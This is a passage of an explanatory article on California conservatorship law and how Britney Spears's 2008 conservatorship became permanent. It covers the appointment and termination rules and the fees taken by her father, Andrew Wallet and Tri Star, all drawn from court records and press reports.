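# The Britney Spears conservatorship and the difficulty of ending a guardianship

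## What a California conservatorship is and how one can end

From February 2008 to November 2021, the American singer Britney Spears lived under a conservatorship, a California court order that gives one person legal control over another adult's personal life, money or both. The law treated her as unable to manage her own affairs during those years, yet she recorded albums, toured, and headlined about 250 shows in one Las Vegas residency. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of a reform bill, *AB 1194 (Low)* (2021), that she had earned tens of millions of dollars while under her father's legal control.

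Most other American states call a conservatorship of an adult a guardianship. In California, the court puts a conservator in charge of an adult, who is called the conservatee. A conservator of the person decides on matters such as care and residence, and a conservator of the estate handles money, property and contracts. One individual may hold both roles. The rules are in the state's Probate Code. The Legislature changed several of them in 2021 and 2022, but the changes took effect after Spears's conservatorship had ended, so the older rules governed her entire case.

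### Three kinds of conservatorship

Before 1957, anyone who wanted authority over an adult's affairs in California had to petition for a guardianship, and a court had to find the adult "incompetent" or "insane". People who needed help often avoided guardianship because of the label. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the Legislature created the conservatorship to avoid that stigma and to reach more people, including those who needed help with only some parts of life. So a judge appointing a conservator in 2008 did not have to find the person insane, or incompetent in every part of life.

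Spears was under a general probate conservatorship. California also has a limited conservatorship for adults with developmental disabilities. Under the California Probate Code's *Persons For Whom Conservator May Be Appointed* (2010), a court may order a limited conservatorship only to the extent that the person's proven limitations require, and the conservatee keeps every right that the order does not expressly give to the conservator.

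A separate statute, the Lanterman-Petris-Short Act, covers mental-health conservatorships, which are for people left "gravely disabled" by a mental disorder or chronic alcoholism. In most cases, this means they can't provide for their own food, clothing or shelter. A conservator under that act can place someone in a psychiatric facility and, if the court order allows it, require treatment. A probate conservator generally can't use a locked facility or authorise psychotropic drugs unless the conservatee has dementia and the court grants special powers. A mental-health conservatorship expires after a year unless somebody renews it, while a general probate conservatorship does not expire.

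### The tests for appointment

Under section 1801 of the Probate Code, a judge could appoint a conservator of the person for someone who could not properly meet their "personal needs for physical health, food, clothing, or shelter". The judge could appoint a conservator of the estate for someone "substantially unable" to manage their own money or to "resist fraud or undue influence". Isolated incidents of carelessness with money were not enough on their own. If someone met both tests, the judge could appoint a conservator of the person and estate.

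The person seeking a conservatorship had to prove the case by clear and convincing evidence, a standard between the ordinary civil one (more likely than not) and the criminal one (beyond reasonable doubt). The California Code (2024) lists the last amendment to section 1801 as a 1995 act that took effect in January 1996, so the tests that applied in 2008 still apply. The judge also had to expressly find that a conservatorship was the least restrictive alternative that would protect the person. An investigator employed by the court looked into the petition before the hearing, and the proposed conservatee could demand a jury.

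Some people have argued that this standard is too low for what is at stake. In 1979, the California Supreme Court required proof beyond reasonable doubt for mental-health conservatorships. The next year, in *Conservatorship of Sanderson*, a woman who had testified "I want to be on my own, come and go as I please" asked the state's Court of Appeal to apply the same standard to her case. The Legislature later wrote the lower standard into the Code for probate cases.

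Neither test depends on whether someone can work. A person with a demanding job can still meet the estate test if a judge finds that she cannot stop other people from taking her money. The test for a conservator of the person is harder to reconcile with a full performing schedule, though a conservator could argue that the person was fed, housed and healthy because others were taking care of her.

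### Capacity, undue influence and whose judgement counts

Capacity is the legal ability to make a given kind of decision. Someone may have the capacity to make a will but not to sign a recording contract. Spectrum Institute, a disability-rights advocacy group, quotes section 810 of the Probate Code, under which everyone is presumed to have capacity until someone proves otherwise.

Undue influence is pressure by another person strong enough to replace someone's own will. Lenehan (2026), in slides for a county bar association, points out that a person with full capacity can still be subject to it. *Establishing a Conservatorship Based Upon Undue Influence*, a guide for practitioners, adds that a petition on this ground will seek at least a conservatorship of the estate. The ground looks hard to escape once a court has accepted it. A person can show that she understands a bank statement, but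 it is much less obvious how she would show that she can resist pressure over her money when somebody else controls it.

Anyone who represents another person also has to choose between arguing for what the person says they want (the expressed-wishes standard) and arguing for what the representative thinks is good for them (the best-interests standard). If a conservatee wants to end her conservatorship but her lawyer believes she is safer in it, the lawyer would file the petition under the first standard but might not under the second.

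Before 2021, the Code leaned towards a best-interests standard but did not fully adopt one. The Legislature's stated intent was for periodic reviews to consider "the best interests of the conservatee", and it added the conservatee's expressed wishes only in the 2022 amendments. A conservator had to accommodate the conservatee's desires unless that would breach the conservator's duties or cost the estate too much. A commentary on JD Supra, a legal news site, called the law and practice at the time "foggy" about the role of court-appointed counsel, the lawyer the court chooses for the conservatee. The Legislature rewrote the provision on such counsel in 2021.

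### What a conservatee loses and keeps

Most of the rights that a conservatee loses automatically concern money. Under the California Probate Code's *Capacity To Bind Or Obligate Conservatorship Estate* (2007), appointing a conservator of the estate is itself a ruling that the conservatee cannot make transactions that bind the estate. The conservatee keeps other rights unless a judge takes a further step.

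| Matter | Default position in 2008 | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts, sales, gifts and debts that bind the estate | Lost | A court order permitting particular transactions |
| Wages from a job | Kept, outside the estate | A court order |
| A personal allowance | Kept, if the court had authorised one | A court order |
| Making a will | Kept | Ordinary legal challenges to a will |
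| Buying necessaries for oneself, a spouse and young children | Kept, within reason | Ordinary contract law |
| Marrying | Kept | A separate ruling on capacity to marry |
| Voting | Kept | A separate finding about voter registration |
| Asking a court to end the conservatorship | Kept | Nothing in the chapter on termination |

Conservatees in California keep the right to vote unless a court disqualifies them, although people often claim that all conservatees lose it. Under the California Probate Code's *Disqualification From Voting* (2007), a judge had to find specifically that the person was not capable of completing a voter registration affidavit. Under today's narrower test, a court may disqualify a conservatee only on clear and convincing evidence that the person cannot communicate a desire to vote, according to the California Secretary of State. Despite another common misconception,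 the California Probate Code's *Capacity of Conservatee to Marry* (2005) provides that the appointment of a conservator does not affect the person's capacity to marry, although the conservator can ask the court to rule on it.

Under the California Probate Code's *Definitions And General Provisions* (2009), an employer pays wages directly to the conservatee, who controls them as if no conservatorship existed. But a court can order otherwise, and the rule refers to wages and salaries, whereas a concert tour runs on contracts. A conservatee could not make contracts that bound the estate. She also needed the court's permission to commit the estate's money to a lawyer of her own choosing.

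Under the same part of the Code, a judge who widened or narrowed a conservatee's power to make transactions could put an end date in the order, which then lapsed on that date unless the court extended it. Although the drafters provided for end dates in these orders, they did not set one for the general conservatorship.

### The ways out

Under the California Probate Code's *Termination* (2005), a general conservatorship continues until the conservatee dies or a court orders it to end. If the conservator dies or resigns, the conservatorship continues and the court can fill the vacancy. A limited conservatorship also ends if the conservator dies.

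The conservatee could petition the court to end the conservatorship, and so could the conservator, a spouse or domestic partner, any relative or friend, or any "other interested person". The same people could appear at the hearing to oppose the petition, and the conservatee could demand a jury. If the court found that the conservatorship was "no longer required", or that the original grounds for it no longer existed, the court had to end it.

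The petition had to state facts showing that the conservatorship was no longer required, and the case then went forward under ordinary civil procedure. The California Probate Code's chapter on termination sets neither a burden nor a standard of proof, and its hearing rule, *Section 1863* (2020), reads the same as it did in 2005. In civil cases, the party who asks the court to act usually has to prove the case on the balance of probabilities, so the natural reading is that a conservatee who wanted to end the conservatorship had to show that she no longer needed a conservator. Her lawyer could have argued from the presumption of capacity that the burden lay with the other side. But that argument would have been hard to win, because a judge had already ruled against her on capacity for transactions by appointing a conservator of the estate.

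If that reading is right, evidence too weak to establish a conservatorship could be enough to keep one in place. Suppose the evidence makes it 60 per cent likely that someone needs a conservator. Courts attach no official number to clear and convincing evidence, but it means a high probability, and 60 per cent would probably fall short. A judge would then have to refuse a first appointment but, on the same evidence, deny a petition to terminate an existing conservatorship. The 2021 amendments reversed this, at least on paper. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1663 (Maienschein)* (2022), the court must now terminate a conservatorship unless clear and convincing evidence shows that the person still meets the criteria.

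### Periodic review

The court was supposed to review a conservatorship periodically, even if nobody filed a petition. The California Probate Code's *Periodic Review of Conservatorship* (2005) required a review after one year and then every two years. A *Los Angeles Times* series on abuses by conservators led to reforms in 2006, and the tighter schedule they introduced was in force when the Spears case began. Under the California Probate Code's *Periodic Review Of Conservatorship* (2009), an investigator visited after six months, at one year, and then yearly. If the court was satisfied with the conservator, it could set its next review two years ahead. The investigator still visited in the year between and filed a status report, and if that report was favourable, the court did not have to hold a hearing.

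The investigator had to visit without warning the conservator, unless the court ordered otherwise, and tell the conservatee that she was under a conservatorship and who the conservator was. The investigator also had to determine whether she wanted to petition to end the conservatorship, whether she still needed it, and whether the conservator was acting in her best interests. The report went to the judge, the conservator, the lawyers and close relatives, and was otherwise confidential. The court charged the conservatee for the investigation unless paying would be a hardship.

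A review did not normally end a conservatorship by itself. If the conservatee told the investigator that she wanted the conservatorship to end, or if the judge concluded that a termination hearing would be in her best interests, the court had to notify her lawyer, or appoint one if she had none, to file the petition. A conservatee who already had a lawyer therefore depended on that lawyer to turn her request to the investigator into a hearing.

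The Legislature defunded the tighter review schedule in 2011. The California Probate Code (2025) still excuses courts from the 2006 review duties until the Legislature appropriates money for them, which leaves the older schedule of a review after one year and then every two years. Closer review was optional for about ten of the thirteen years Spears spent under conservatorship.

### If nobody files

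A general conservatorship continued if nobody filed a petition and the reviews were favourable. The Code made one exception, requiring the court to terminate the conservatorship if the investigator could not find the conservatee and the conservator, without a good excuse, failed to produce her within 15 days of receiving notice.

A mental-health conservatorship, by contrast, ends automatically after one year under the California Welfare and Institutions Code's *Conservatorship For Gravely Disabled Persons* (2009). The court clerk sends notice at least 60 days before it ends. To renew it for another year, the conservator must file a new petition with the opinions of two physicians or psychologists that the person is still gravely disabled. If no petition is filed, the court issues a decree ending the conservatorship. In *Baber v. Superior Court (Hill)* (1980), the California Court of Appeal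 held that the conservatee has the same protections at renewal as at the start, including a jury trial and proof beyond reasonable doubt.

The one-year expiry is not absolute. A conservator who carries on in good faith past the deadline can get a retroactive appointment. A conservatee who wants to leave before the year is up has to prove that he is no longer gravely disabled, according to a 1990 appeal ruling, *Conservatorship of Everette M.*, excerpted by the legal research site Alexi. If he waits until the year ends, the burden of proof returns to the conservator.

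There is a case for giving general conservatorships no expiry date. Many conservatees have conditions such as advanced dementia, from which they will not recover, so a new trial every year would cost their estates money and the judge would learn nothing new. That argument is much weaker for a conservatee in her twenties whose condition might change.

A child's guardianship has a built-in end date, so no one has to argue for ending it. Under the California Probate Code's *Termination* (2009), it ended when the child reached majority at eighteen. Under the California Rules of Court's *Termination of guardianship* (2024), a guardian of the person does not have to file anything for this to happen. The Legislature has since allowed such a guardianship to continue until twenty-one, but under the current *Probate Code section 1600*, only if the young person requests the extension or consents to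 it.

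## 2008: how an order meant for days became permanent

Spears filed for divorce in November 2006, two months after the birth of her second son, and lost legal custody of both boys in October 2007. Between 30 and 100 photographers trailed her when she went out. She had fired her manager and become estranged from her parents, and a court had ordered her to take random drug tests. Sam Lutfi, who said she had hired him as her new manager, had moved into her house. Most of these details come from the California Court of Appeal's *Lutfi v. Spears* (2015), a ruling in Lutfi's later lawsuit against the family. The judges had to read the evidence in the way most favourable to him, so the ruling's account of those months is largely his.

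### The two holds and the petition

On 3 January 2008, according to the California Court of Appeal, Spears shut herself and one of her sons in a bathroom. After a call to the police, she spent about a day at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center on an involuntary psychiatric hold. California allows such a hold for up to 72 hours when a person is a danger to themselves or others. On 31 January, paramedics with a police escort took her to UCLA Medical Center for a second hold.

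A hold gives doctors time to evaluate a patient but gives relatives no authority over the patient. The day after the second hold began, Britney's father, James "Jamie" Spears, asked the probate court to make him her conservator. According to MTV News' *Britney Spears' Dad Gains Control Over Her Affairs*, both parents had wanted to serve alongside an independent third party.

Jamie Spears also applied for a restraining order against Lutfi. He said in his application that Lutfi was controlling his daughter's life, home and finances, and that she could not get the treatment she needed while Lutfi was interfering. Her mother, Lynne Spears, declared that Lutfi had disabled the cars and the house phones and had talked of putting ground-up pills in her daughter's food. Lutfi testified that Lynne's allegations were untrue.

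The family blamed the crisis on Lutfi. If they were right, a restraining order might have dealt with much of it, and the court granted one the same day. But Spears could have let him back in. He also reportedly held a power of attorney over her affairs, which the conservatorship cancelled, according to MTV News.

### The hearing on 1 February

Reva Goetz, a court commissioner sitting as the judge, heard the petition on the afternoon of Friday 1 February. She made Jamie Spears conservator of the person and put him in charge of the estate together with a lawyer, Andrew Wallet. Under the order he could restrict his daughter's visitors, post guards around the clock and see her medical records, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Spears' father given temporary control* (2008). The order was to last until Monday, when Goetz would hold another hearing. The newspaper also reported that nobody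 at the Friday hearing described Britney Spears's condition.

Jacqueline Butcher, then a close friend of Lynne Spears, told Ronan Farrow and Jia Tolentino, "The whole process was maybe 10 minutes." They interviewed her for an investigation that *The New Yorker* published in July 2021. Marco News' *Britney Spears called 911 to report abuse* (2021) quoted this remark, and Pedestrian.TV quoted the rest: "No one testified. No questions were asked."

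In KRWG's radio interview *Breaking Down The Details of Britney Spears' Conservatorship* (2021), Tolentino said Butcher's testimony was central to putting the conservatorship in place, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that "no one testified". Perhaps Butcher's evidence reached the court on paper. According to Cheat Sheet, Butcher had spent more than an hour telling the lawyer about the previous few days and went to the courthouse expecting to say more.

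Butcher supported the order because she wanted Spears away from Lutfi. "It was supposed to be temporary," she said of the conservatorship, and admitted she hadn't known how one worked. She said Lynne Spears expected it to last a few months. Butcher now says she "helped a corrupt family seize all this control". Jamie Spears denies wrongdoing and says he acted in his daughter's best interests.

Butcher was recalling these events thirteen years later and regrets what she did, so her account deserves some caution. But newspapers from February 2008 support her main point, as they reported that the order would end the following Monday.

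### The five-day notice rule

Spears would normally have had five days' warning of the hearing. According to the Judicial Council of California's *Probate Conservatorships and Guardianships*, the 2006 reforms required this notice before a court appointed a temporary conservator. They also required the proposed conservatee to attend unless the court excused her, and a court investigator to report in every case. A judge could waive the notice for good cause, but under a rule that was a month old when the Spears case began, the person seeking the waiver had to file a separate application.

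The order that followed the second hearing does not explain why Spears did not receive this warning. It records only that notice had been given or dispensed with, without specifying which.

Bettys' Hope, a charity that campaigns against the way California's probate courts work, argued in its *Supplement to Petition to Terminate Conservatorship of the Person and Estate* (2021) that there had been no emergency to justify a waiver. It pointed out that Spears was in hospital and well enough to telephone lawyers.

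The timing supports the court's decision to waive notice. Spears's 72-hour hold began on 31 January and would have expired on 3 February, but five days' notice from the filing would have run until 6 February. Unless the doctors extended her stay, she could have gone home before any hearing, and Lutfi had lived there until that Friday.

That argument justifies only a short order, followed soon by a proper hearing at which Spears could answer. She did not attend the second hearing because Goetz excused her on medical grounds. Goetz also directed that court papers go to Samuel Ingham, her court-appointed lawyer, who was to discuss them with her. She could keep only the order appointing him.

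The summons for the permanent petition said that Spears could attend, oppose the petition, hire a lawyer of her choice and demand a jury. Jamie Spears's lawyers sent it to Ingham by fax and post on 27 February. Bettys' Hope claimed that nobody handed it to Spears herself, and that the whole conservatorship was therefore invalid. The document it attached proves that the lawyers sent Ingham the summons, but doesn't rule out that someone served Spears separately.

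### The medical evidence

Goetz closed the courtroom on Monday 4 February to discuss medical issues. Her written order, filed two days later, relied on a declaration by a psychiatrist, J. Edward Spar, and on a report by Ingham. From these she concluded that Spears could not attend the hearing and lacked the capacity to hire a lawyer, which disposed of the one Spears had already found. (Bettys' Hope got its copy of this order from two podcast hosts, having failed to download it from the court's website.)

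It is unclear where Spar's declaration came from. Bettys' Hope noted that his name was missing from the clerk's record of the hearing and from the declarations by Jamie Spears's lawyers that it had found. According to the clerk's record, Ingham asked for a different expert, who was to report confidentially by 13 February on matters including Spears's ability to manage her affairs and her exposure to influence.

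In 2021, the filmmakers behind Netflix's *Britney vs Spears* said an anonymous source had given them a fuller medical report from 2008, which they attributed to Spar. According to the report, as quoted in This Song Is Sick's *Drugs, Desperation, and Dementia*, Spears could not manage her finances "without being subject to undue influence". Spar would not confirm to the filmmakers that anyone had ever brought him in to evaluate her. His refusal is weak evidence either way, since psychiatrists normally keep quiet about whom they have treated or assessed. Michigan Public (2021) said only that he "may have examined" her.

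If the quotation is accurate, the finding was partly about the people around Spears. Her ability to manage her money would depend on who was trying to influence her, which could change even if her health did not.

### The dementia box

HeinOnline's *Overprotected* (2021), a timeline of the case, states that Jamie Spears petitioned for the conservatorship claiming that his daughter had dementia, and that no medical records corroborated the claim. The underlying evidence is narrower. The National's *New BBC documentary reveals Britney Spears's father allegedly claimed the star has* reported that a BBC journalist, Mobeen Azhar, had found what looked like a court form online, with what appeared to be Jamie Spears's signature and a ticked box about dementia. According to Nicki Swift's *The Shocking Claim Britney Spears' Dad Made About Her Mental Health*, the box concerned an order relating to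 "dementia placement or treatment as specified".

That wording is a request for powers. The Judicial Council's December 2007 draft of a conservatorship order had a line the judge could tick to find that the conservatee had dementia. A line further down allowed the conservator to place the conservatee in a care or nursing facility and to authorise medication for dementia. Later rulings from Ventura County, collected by Trellis, treat this "dementia authority" as a separate request that needs its own attachment.

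If the form is genuine, somebody most likely ticked a box to request particular powers, not to record a doctor's diagnosis. The court could grant those powers only over a person with dementia, so whoever ticked the box was either implying that a 26-year-old singer had the condition or using the form carelessly.

The petitioner may have sought the dementia powers because they offered a way to get some authority over psychiatric treatment from a probate court. An ordinary probate conservator had little such authority, and a spokeswoman for the state's mental health department told reporters that week that a conservator could not force medication on a patient. This motive is a guess, and the February order that Bettys' Hope published deals with the estate, so it doesn't settle whether Goetz granted the powers.

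### The extensions

At the Monday hearing, the court extended the conservatorship by ten days. When the lawyers returned to court on 14 February, they discussed money and Lutfi, whom investigators had spent more than 200 hours trying to serve with the restraining order. According to 6abc, nobody mentioned how Spears had been since she left hospital.

In 2004, Spears had put all her liquid assets into a trust with herself as the only trustee, so the conservators could not reach them. According to court papers, family, friends and household members were paying for her necessities. Goetz made Spears's brother Bryan and a law firm temporary co-trustees, and gave Jamie Spears further powers over matters such as taxes. Each step met a practical need, but the conservatorship had partly created that need by taking control of Spears's affairs away from her when only she could draw on the trust.

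That hearing evidently moved the end date to 10 March. In early March, Goetz moved it again, to 31 July, an extension Access Online reported in *Britney's Dad Retains Control Over Estate For 5 More Months*.

| Decision in 2008 | New end date | Ground given, or matters raised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 4 February | Her welfare after two hospitalisations; Lutfi's alleged control |
| 4 February | 14 February | Medical declaration and Ingham's report on her capacity |
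| 14 February | 10 March | Access to her money; restraining order not yet served |
| Early March | 31 July | None in Access Online's report |
| 31 July | 31 December | None in HeinOnline's timeline |
| 28 October | None | Susceptibility to undue influence; complexity of her business affairs |

The temporary stage lasted 270 days. By comparison, the state's mental-health statute normally limits a temporary conservator to 30 days, as the court noted in *Edward W. v. Lamkins*.

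### From an emergency to a general vulnerability

The question before the court changed between February and October. In the Judicial Council's draft petition for a temporary conservatorship, the petitioner had to give facts showing that the person needed "temporary care, maintenance, and support", or that her property needed protection from loss or injury. He could do this by describing problems from a single week. To extend the order, he had to persuade the judge that the conservatorship should continue until the court decided the main petition.

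On paper, the permanent order required much more. Jamie Spears had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that his daughter met the tests in section 1801, and Goetz had to find that no less restrictive alternative would protect her. According to HeinOnline, Goetz granted the order on the ground that Britney Spears was "susceptible to undue influence". Brooklyn Law School's *"Toxic" Family Feud* quotes a second reason, that the conservatorship was "necessary and appropriate for the complexity of financial and business" matters.

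Both reasons are about money, so they support a conservatorship of the estate. Neither shows that Spears could not meet her own basic needs, which was the test for appointing a conservator of the person. Goetz may have made a separate finding on that in papers the public hasn't seen. If she did not, it is hard to see what justified giving Jamie Spears lasting control over his daughter's personal life as well as her money.

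The danger that had prompted the family's petition, Lutfi's alleged control over Spears, had also receded three months before Goetz made the conservatorship permanent. On 30 July, the day before the temporary order was due to expire, Lutfi signed an agreement not to contact Spears or act on her behalf. In return, the conservators dropped the pending hearing on the restraining order against him.

The conservators could reply that the promise did not end the problem. The court issued a new restraining order against Lutfi in January 2009 and later made it permanent. According to a New York Times investigation carried by the Las Vegas Sun in June 2021, Jamie Spears's representatives have always said that the conservatorship was necessary to protect his daughter from exploitation. But the 2009 order also showed that a court could keep a particular person away from her with a much narrower measure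 than a conservatorship.

A general susceptibility to influence is much harder to end than an emergency. Spears could leave hospital, and Lutfi could leave her house, but she would remain rich and famous, with a complicated business, for as long as she kept working. She had already returned to work by October, and she did not publicly oppose the permanent order.

Until 28 October, the conservatorship had a fixed end date and would lapse unless Goetz extended it. After that, somebody would have to go to court to end it.

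## 2008 to 2018: a working performer judged unable to manage her affairs

Spears went back to work before Goetz made the conservatorship permanent. In February 2008, Goetz found her unable to hire a lawyer for the case. In March, Spears got permission to keep her entertainment lawyer and took a guest role on the sitcom *How I Met Your Mother*. By the end of the year she had released a number one album, *Circus*.

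The tour that followed had 97 shows and grossed an estimated $130 million, according to a New York Times investigation that the NZ Herald carried in December 2021. Goetz had given Jamie Spears and Andrew Wallet the power to make contracts for Britney Spears and run her business, so promoters who wanted to book her dealt with them.

| Year | Work | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Sitcom role; *Circus* | Conservatorship becomes permanent in October |
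| 2009 | *Circus* tour | Father controls her personal life, and her estate jointly with Wallet |
| 2011 | *Femme Fatale* album and tour | Unfit to testify in a lawsuit over her perfume |
| 2012 | Judge on *The X Factor* | Fiancé joins her father as conservator of the person |
| 2013 | *Britney Jean*; Las Vegas residency opens | Fiancé resigns after the engagement ends |
| 2014 | Residency continues | Father gains a share of the residency's revenue |
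| 2016 | *Glory*; more than 50 Las Vegas shows | Gives a deposition; court investigator supports continuing the conservatorship |
| 2017 | Overseas tour; residency closes | No change |
| 2018 | Tour; second residency announced | Wallet asks for $426,000 a year |

In April 2012, Jason Trawick, an agent who was engaged to Spears, became co-conservator of her person. He was also reportedly "deeply involved in the negotiations" for her *X Factor* contract, which was said to be worth $15 million and which Goetz approved.

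### Lawsuits in which she could not testify

In March 2011, the licensing firm Brand Sense Partners sued for more than $10 million, claiming that the estate owed it a 35 per cent commission on a perfume deal. The firm wanted to question Spears under oath, but the court had ruled her unfit to give a deposition or testify. Brand Sense called the idea that she was unfit "a sham" and argued that someone with her schedule could handle the strain of testifying. The case had settled by March 2012.

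Sam Lutfi also had difficulty getting Spears's testimony in his suit against her family. His experts cited a documentary and a television interview as evidence that she answered questions logically. When the case went to trial in 2012, the conservatorship reportedly kept her from testifying, although she was appearing on national television that autumn. She gave a deposition in May 2016.

These rulings can reasonably be defended. Lutfi's case would have required Spears to answer a hostile lawyer's questions about the worst months of her life, which is very different from performing a rehearsed show. A judge might excuse a witness because the questions would harm her, even if she could understand and answer them. This defence is weaker for a dispute about perfume commissions.

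The rulings also benefited the estate, because people who sued it could not question Spears. Ending the conservatorship would have put that protection at risk. Nothing public establishes that the conservators kept it going for this reason.

### Jamie Spears's salary and commissions

Jamie Spears drew a salary of about $16,000 a month from his daughter's estate, or about $2.5 million over thirteen years. He took it through his own company, Spears Management, Inc., according to a filing quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Britney Spears' dad requests pop star to pay nearly $2 million*. For 2019 he received only $128,000, equal to eight months' pay, according to the legal news site Above the Law.

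The estate also paid for his office. He asked the court to raise that payment from $1,200 to $2,000 a month because his rent had "steadily escalated", according to SowetanLIVE's *Britney Spears' conservator earns 500k* (2014).

The court also let Spears's father take a share of her earnings. He received 2.95 per cent on the 2011 *Femme Fatale* tour and, from 2014, 1.5 per cent of the gross revenue from the residency's performances and merchandise. WCBU (2021) reported that Mathew Rosengart, whom Spears hired as her lawyer in July 2021, put these commissions at about $500,000 for the tour and at least $2.1 million for the residency. The tour commission implies a base of about $17 million, so the percentage probably applied to Spears's own earnings from the tour and not to all ticket sales.

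The second figure is easier to check. Caesars Entertainment, which owned the casino, said the residency grossed $137,695,392 from 248 shows, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Britney Spears’ Vegas future dormant after manager Larry Rudolph splits*. Jamie Spears's 1.5 per cent would be about $2.07 million before any merchandise.

His salary and commissions come to a little over $5 million, and the office adds perhaps another $250,000. The New York Times estimated his total at $6 million. The Las Vegas Sun reported that the court approved percentages for him on several other deals, which may account for some of the difference.

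An average show at the residency grossed about $555,000, so Jamie Spears made roughly $8,300 each time his daughter performed. Two shows brought him slightly more than his monthly salary. As conservator of the person, he was supposed to look after her health and welfare, which could mean telling her to rest, but he earned less whenever she rested. W. Michael Hensley, a California probate lawyer who was not involved in the case, called the dual role "fraught with conflict".

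Rosengart argued that Jamie Spears had taken an agent's or manager's cut without doing the job. Britney Spears already had a manager, Larry Rudolph, who ran the residency. Alex Weingarten, a lawyer for Jamie Spears, replied that his client had always run the estate in Britney's best interests, and that the court, the co-conservator and her court-appointed lawyer had approved his decisions.

Spears received an allowance, which started at $1,500 a week and had reached $2,000 by 2016. In August 2021 her lawyers complained in *Non-Appearance Ex Parte Application for an Order Advancing the September 29 Hearing* (Rosengart, Rowen and colleagues, 2021) that her father was paying himself $2,000 a month more than he allotted to her. The comparison is a little unfair, since an allowance covers only personal spending and the rest of the estate still belonged to her, though she couldn't decide how to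 spend it.

### Andrew Wallet and the "hybrid business model"

Wallet's salary was more than twice Jamie Spears's. In an affidavit of 15 October 2018, he asked the court for $426,000 a year, according to Smail's *What To Know About Britney Spears' Former Co-Conservator Andrew Wallet*. Three days later, Britney Spears announced a second Las Vegas residency, as Morris (2018) reported in *Las Vegas Becomes the Secret Weapon of Musicians in a Spotify World*.

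Wallet was probably asking to keep a rate he already had, although many accounts treat this as a large raise. Above the Law (2019) wrote that his pay was "bumped" to $426,000 that November, and Fox Business' *Who is on Britney Spears' payroll?* describes him negotiating a raise to that sum in 2018. But the court order that SowetanLIVE quoted in February 2014 had already awarded him exactly $426,000 for that year, in monthly payments of $35,500. The order covered only 2014, so his pay could have fallen afterwards and he could have been asking to restore it, but that seems less likely.

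Wallet argued that he had brought "stability and leadership" to Spears's career. He said he had kept "literally hundreds of people" in check, including vendors, dancers and hair stylists, who could have brought her "financial disaster". He also pointed to her "increased wellbeing and her capacity to be engaged", and predicted that the next few years would be "very lucrative". He called the conservatorship a "hybrid business model".

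Wallet cited Spears's improved wellbeing to support his pay, but that improvement was also a reason to ask whether she still needed a conservator. He could have answered that someone well enough to perform may still be easy to exploit, and that a bigger business gives other people more to take.

Using the complexity of Spears's business affairs to justify the conservatorship would make it very hard to end, because each successful tour or residency would strengthen the case for keeping it. That complexity was one of the reasons for the permanent order in 2008, and a court investigator cited her complex finances again in 2016.

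Wallet resigned in March 2019, two months after Spears cancelled the second residency, and received $100,000 under his resignation agreement. In August 2020, Jamie Spears asked the court to bring Wallet back. Spears's lawyer objected that Wallet had been "extremely expensive" and that her father had "hand-picked" him, according to Entertainment Tonight's *Britney Spears Doesn't Want to Perform*. Jamie Spears said the objections were full of factual misstatements, but he withdrew the request that October. Wallet has said his pay was "more than fair" and that other professionals would have received over $1 million a year for the same work.

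### Tri Star

Tri Star Sports & Entertainment Group, a Tennessee firm owned by Louise "Lou" Taylor, managed the finances of Spears's career. It had ties to her father before the conservatorship began. The New York Times found that Tri Star had lent him at least $40,000 around January 2008, when he was working as a cook, and that he still owed the money when he hired the firm for the *Circus* tour.

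Emails that Rosengart later filed in court suggest that Taylor also helped with the planning. On 17 January 2008, two weeks before the petition, she wrote to Jamie Spears that Wallet and Tri Star would serve as co-conservators with him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Britney Spears’ lawyer* (2022). The court appointed Wallet but not Tri Star.

Taylor's lawyer, Charles Harder, said she did not push to create a conservatorship. The email is consistent with that, since she could have been helping with a plan the family had already chosen. It is harder to reconcile with any suggestion that she became involved only later, as a hired accountant.

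Harder described the loan as small and "later repaid", and said it had no effect on Tri Star's work for the estate. Anthony Palmieri, then the incoming president of the National Guardianship Association, which represents conservators, said, "It reeks of conflict of interest." The loan was small beside Spears's fortune, but it mattered because Jamie Spears owed money to her business manager, which he was supposed to choose, negotiate a fee with and dismiss if it did badly.

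By December 2009, Tri Star was finalising a contract to manage the estate's business as well as the tour's. Its fee was 5 per cent of Spears's "adjusted gross entertainment revenue", a term Harder declined to explain. Five per cent of the residency's total gross would be about $6.9 million, but the adjusted revenue was presumably lower than the gross.

This fee fell when Spears stopped working in January 2019. Taylor then asked Jamie Spears for a minimum of $500,000 a year, and he agreed. Rosengart and colleagues said that about $200,000 had been due at the time, so the new minimum cost the estate over $300,000 more for no additional work. A lawyer for Jamie Spears called the fees reasonable. The guaranteed minimum reduced Tri Star's incentive to get her back on stage, but she paid it out of savings while earning much less.

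In a court filing reported by The Press and Journal, Tri Star denied improper conduct and said it had submitted regular accountings without objection from Spears. The New York Times described those accountings as very detailed about small purchases, such as $8.08 at a cookie shop, and vague about the business. The conservatorship told the court in several reports that it would be "impractical to fit the business activities and transactions" into the traditional format, and the judge approved the reports anyway.

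### The residency contract

Spears's first contract with the Planet Hollywood casino reportedly paid her $30 million to perform 48 shows a year for two years, and she later extended it through 2017, according to Business Insider's *Las Vegas' Planet Hollywood Casino Hit The Jackpot With Britney Spears*.

The Irish Examiner's *Britney to stay under father's conservatorship while in LA* reported that Spears's contract with Caesars required her father and several lawyers to keep control of her finances and other parts of her life. Another press report from 2013 said instead that either the casino or the estate could call off the deal if the conservatorship ended. Both are second-hand accounts of a private contract, and they disagree on whether it required the conservatorship to continue.

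Caesars would have had an ordinary commercial reason to want such a term. It was committing a theatre to one performer for two years, and it had negotiated with the conservators, who could bind Spears's estate. If they lost their authority, Caesars could not be sure who would manage the show or whether Spears would want to continue.

A cancellation term could not have stopped a judge from ending a conservatorship that Spears no longer needed, but she would have risked her largest source of income by asking the judge to end it. The casino, her father and Tri Star would also have stood to lose money. The conservators agreed to the contract on her behalf, so if the reports are right, they accepted a term that made their own removal more costly.

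### Paying the lawyers on both sides

A conservatee in California normally pays her court-appointed lawyer and, with the court's approval, her conservator's lawyers. In Spears's case, the court approved $1.5 million in payments to the conservators, lawyers and others in December 2008, and by March 2009 the lawyers alone had cost her more than $2.7 million.

Paying a conservator's legal fees from the conservatee's estate makes sense while everyone is working for the conservatee. A relative of modest means could not otherwise afford to serve, and a conservator often needs legal advice to protect the estate. But once the conservatee wants the conservator removed, she has to pay the lawyers who oppose her request.

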